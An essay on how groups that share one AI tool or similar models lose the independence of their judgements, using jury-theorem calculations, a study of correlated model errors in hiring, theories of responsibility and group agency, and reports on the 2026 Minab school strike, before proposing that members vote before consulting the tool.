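Suppose eleven engineers vote on whether a damaged bridge is safe to reopen. Each is right 70% of the time, and one engineer's mistake doesn't make anybody else's more likely. The majority goes wrong only if at least six of them are mistaken about the same bridge. It is right with probability

∑ C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.92,

where the sum runs from *k* = 6 to 11 and C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of eleven. The French mathematician Condorcet published results of this kind in 1785, and people have used them to defend juries and committees ever since.

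Now all eleven engineers get the same AI tool, which is right 80% of the time. When the tool and an engineer disagree, the tool is right 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, of the time, so an engineer who knows nothing else should follow it. If all of them do, each engineer's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the group's falls from 92% to 80%, because all eleven votes now match the tool's answer.

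| Engineers who always follow the tool | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% |
| 1 | 93.2% |
| 2 | 92.6% |
| 3 | 90.1% |
| 4 | 86.3% |
| 5 | 82.3% |
| 6 or more | 80.0% |

One follower helps a little, because a vote that is right 80% of the time replaces one that is right 70%. With three or more followers, the group does worse than it would without the tool. Six followers are a majority, so the other five members' votes cannot change the result.

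This can happen even if nobody defers to the tool completely. Suppose each engineer follows the tool on half of all questions, chosen at random, and judges the rest alone. Each engineer is right 75% of the time, but the majority is right only about 83% of the time. When the tool is wrong, the majority is right only about 15% of the time.

These figures assume a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, equally able engineers, and mistakes that are independent of one another and of the tool's. Colleagues have often read the same inspection report, so they already share some mistakes. Their majority would be right less than 92% of the time, and sharing a tool would reduce their accuracy by less. A group would do better to follow a tool that was right 95% of the time than to ignore it. Sharing a tool is risky when it is more accurate than any one member but less accurate than the group, and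 testing members one at a time won't reveal this risk.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Giving a group's members different AI models may not keep their judgements independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

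Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for company and design. A model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Some of this overlap may be harmless, since a good model that errs may tend to pick the wrong answer closest to the right one. The models are now well out of date, but the pattern gives no reason to expect today's more accurate models to be more independent.

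Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who ranked 60 real CVs for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If all the employers used one model, they would interview the same 15 people, and the other 45 (75%) would get no interviews. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get none. When each employer used a model chosen at random, about 20% of applicants still got none. Some of them may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure doesn't measure unfairness.

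The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman have argued that an arbitrary rule at one employer does not necessarily wrong anyone, but that the same rule can shut a person out of a whole field of work if every employer applies it. Each employer in the simulation could truthfully tell a rejected applicant to try elsewhere, but this would hardly help someone whom all the models rated badly.

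Sharing a model also had benefits. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person, so an applicant who turned down an offer left that job open to someone else. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. Sending only a few applications was also less of a disadvantage. Someone who applied for 30 jobs was about seven times as likely to be hired as someone who applied for one when employers ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Employers did worst with a shared model and best when each used a recent model from a different company, which suggests that a model's accuracy can matter more to them than its independence from other employers' models.

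Government agencies and research teams could have the same problem without noticing it. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that AI agents' starting preferences will determine decisions in science and policy if experts defer to the agents, as the analysts in their trial mostly did. If five agencies evaluated a farm subsidy with the same agent and reached the same conclusion, a minister might treat the results as five independent confirmations, although they could amount to little more than a single evaluation.

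A shared tool can also help a group use its members' different views. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Science* on a system that mediated between small groups of people in Britain who disagreed about issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Participants first wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted statements that the group might agree on. It predicted how each person would rank them, then revised the leading statement after participants criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the discussions left the groups less divided. This system collected everybody's opinion before it offered a statement, whereas the engineers saw their tool's output before they formed their own opinions. But the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and a group can agree on something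 false. One mediator working with thousands of groups could also nudge them all towards the kinds of compromise it tends to produce.

### How much each vote counted

If the engineers reopen the bridge by eleven votes to none and it collapses, none of them changed the result. Each can say that the bridge would have reopened anyway. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure for such cases. The degree of responsibility of one factor for an outcome is

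1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before that factor becomes decisive. If the factor isn't a cause at all, its degree is 0. In an 11–0 vote, five of the other engineers would have to switch sides before the sixth remaining vote decided the matter, so each engineer has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1.

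Suppose all eleven voted to reopen the bridge because the tool recommended it. Reversing the recommendation would reverse every vote, so the recommendation has a degree of 1, while each engineer's vote still has a degree of 1/6. If only four engineers had followed the tool and the other seven had reached the same conclusion independently, reversing the recommendation would leave a 7–4 majority for reopening. Two more votes would have to change to reverse the decision, so the recommendation would have a degree of 1/3.

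These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so the recommendation's degree of 1 doesn't lower the engineers' degrees. Everyone in a chain of approvals can have a degree of 1 if each of them alone could have stopped the process. An engineer who always follows the tool scores 0 on Douer and Meyer's measure, because the tool's output fully predicts the vote, but 1/6 on this one, because the vote could still have changed the outcome if others had voted differently.

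A degree of responsibility of 1 doesn't make the tool blameworthy. A typing error in the inspection report would also have a degree of 1 if correcting it would have kept the bridge closed. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, which both matter to moral responsibility. They define a separate "degree of blame", which depends on what a person knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that in legal arguments, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know.

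In the bridge example, any moral responsibility lies with the people who could have arranged things differently. The head of the panel may have shown everyone the recommendation before the vote without asking whether this would weaken the vote. The tool's provider may have known that the tool misjudges bridges of this type. The engineers also bear some responsibility if they followed the tool on a question they could easily have checked. An engineer who reasonably believed that the other ten were judging independently has a better excuse than one who knew that all eleven were copying the same answer.

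People tend to pick out unusual events as causes, so their sense of what is normal can distort these judgements. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement of the theory that accounts for this. If everyone in an organisation routinely follows the software, a person who overrides it and is wrong will stand out as the cause of the harm, while eleven people who make the same mistake by following it may not.

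### The problem of many hands

When many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard to find out who is responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He argued that officials remain personally responsible for their own contributions, including what they failed to do. An official who drafts a misleading summary, for example, is still responsible for it after a minister signs it. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have known little, and blaming everyone equally, because people contribute in different ways and to different degrees.

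When a group shares an AI tool, people at the provider also affect the result, and the tool makes everyone's contribution look smaller. But it can leave a better record than a meeting would. Investigators could answer some of Thompson's questions from a log of what the tool recommended, who saw it and what they did next, provided that somebody keeps the log and they can read it.

Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their book *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organisation can itself be responsible, in addition to its members. One of their reasons is that a group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think. Suppose a bridge is safe only if its foundations and its cables are both sound, and three engineers have to decide:

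| | Foundations sound? | Cables sound? | Reopen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Third engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose two of a group's three members think a bridge is unsafe, but for different reasons, so that each possible fault worries only one of them. If the group votes on each fault separately and bases its decision on those votes, it reopens the bridge. If it votes only on whether the bridge is safe, the bridge stays closed. The outcome depends on the voting procedure as well as the members' opinions, so an AI tool that drew up the agenda could settle it without changing anybody's mind.

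List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong options, can understand and get evidence about them, and has the control needed to choose. A highways authority that buys the tool usually meets all three conditions. It can decide whether to use the tool, test it on bridges whose condition it already knows, and withdraw it. So the authority is responsible for relying on the tool, and for mistakes that testing would have found, even though it didn't make the recommendations itself.

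A small council that depends on one vendor and cannot inspect the software has less understanding and less control. If the vendor hid a known fault, most of the blame moves to the vendor. But an authority can also cause its own ignorance, for example by dismissing the only engineers who could have evaluated the tool. That ignorance is a poor excuse, as it is for a doctor who skips the training session.

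On List and Pettit's view, an organisation can be responsible for a failure while a manager who ignored test results is also at fault. This responds to the objection that holding an organisation responsible lets individuals escape blame, especially if taxpayers or shareholders end up paying the fine. The view is most useful when each person did roughly what the job required and the failure lay in how the organisation had divided the work.

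Twenty employers that use similar models are harder to deal with than a single organisation, because no procedure connects them and none of them chose to exclude an applicant from all twenty jobs. The provider, or a regulator with data from several employers, is better placed to see that they are all rejecting the same applicant. Kim and colleagues note that laws such as New York City's require companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that hardly anyone has studied correlations between models or between firms that share them.

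### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other reports put the number of children killed at 123 or more. American officials have told several news organisations that US forces were involved.

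The US military was using the Maven Smart System, which is powered by Palantir's software. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary. O'Connor says the system helped US and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

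There is still no official explanation. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, an investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were calling for the results. The Pentagon still hadn't released them by 26 November.

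Most of what the public knows about the strike comes from officials speaking to reporters. In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the unreleased review, who named flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. Erfan (2026) summarises that report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline mentions only AI. O'Connor also mentions reports of ignored warnings.

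Palantir says there is no evidence that its Maven software was at fault in the strike on a school in Iran (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

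These accounts could all be true. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed. Software can process an outdated record exactly as designed and still present a school as a military target. A human can also make the final decision with no realistic way to notice the mistake. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Amodei said who held formal authority but not who had real authority.

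Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, though, so that rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. No one has published which parts of the targeting process the software handled in this case.

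Suppose a strike goes ahead only if an analyst, a reviewer and a commander all approve it. Each approval has a degree of responsibility of 1, because withholding any one of them would prevent the strike. Whether an individual is to blame depends on what that person knew or should have known, which the public can't yet judge in the case of Minab. Each of the three may also assume that another will check the age of the imagery. The organisation is responsible for ensuring that somebody has that job and enough time to do it.

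This kind of failure can happen without AI. In 1988 the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that past harm often came from assumptions nobody challenged. AI that copies the existing process can make the same mistakes faster. Lewis cares more about "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than about whether a person or a machine decides.

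The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary criticises the lack of a rule that, after a strike gravely harms civilians, would require the military to pause, submit to an independent audit and account publicly for what happened. Such a rule wouldn't settle who is to blame, but it would make it harder for an organisation to put off answering. Answerability in Kiener's sense requires an explanation even from people who did everything properly. The families in Minab have not had an explanation, and a provider that doesn't know how its model was used can't supply its part of one.

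### Voting before asking

The engineers can benefit from the tool without giving up their independence. They could cast secret votes first and use the tool only to settle a 6–5 split. At least seven of them are right 79.0% of the time, and the vote splits 6–5 one way or the other 18.9% of the time. Since the tool is right in 80% of those close cases, the group's accuracy is

0.790 + 0.8 × 0.189 ≈ 0.94.

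This is better than the engineers' 92% or the tool's 80%. Independent votes are still useful even when the tool is more accurate than the whole group. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the engineers should follow it unless at least eight of them have independently disagreed with it. Following this rule, they will be right about 97% of the time. The calculation needs realistic estimates of how accurate the people and the tool are, which a group could get by recording its first votes and comparing them with what happened.

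In a 2017 experiment without AI, Joshua Becker and colleagues had participants make numerical estimates, see other people's estimates and revise their own. When influence was spread evenly, the group's average became more accurate. When one person was connected to everybody else, the others moved towards that person's estimate, which improved accuracy only if it pulled them towards the correct answer. An AI tool that everyone consults has a similar central position, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly people would follow one.

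Asking people to answer first may not be enough if they can change their answers later, as Jones and colleagues' participants often did. A group gets more protection if it counts the first votes, or at least records them and asks members to explain any change. This takes time, and members who learn something important from the tool need a way to say so.

Using different models helps too, but less than you would expect from the number of models, as Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation showed. As a hypothetical example, if eleven models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. If they all got the same 10% of questions wrong, the majority could be right at most 90% of the time, however many models were added.

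A second model is also an unreliable check on the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, those less accurate than it scored too high, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. Different brand names are therefore not a good test of whether models are independent. A group would do better to run candidate models on past cases with known answers and pick accurate ones that fail on different cases. The engineers could test themselves in the same way, since a colleague who is right less often but notices what the models miss may be more useful to the panel than one who nearly always agrees with the models.
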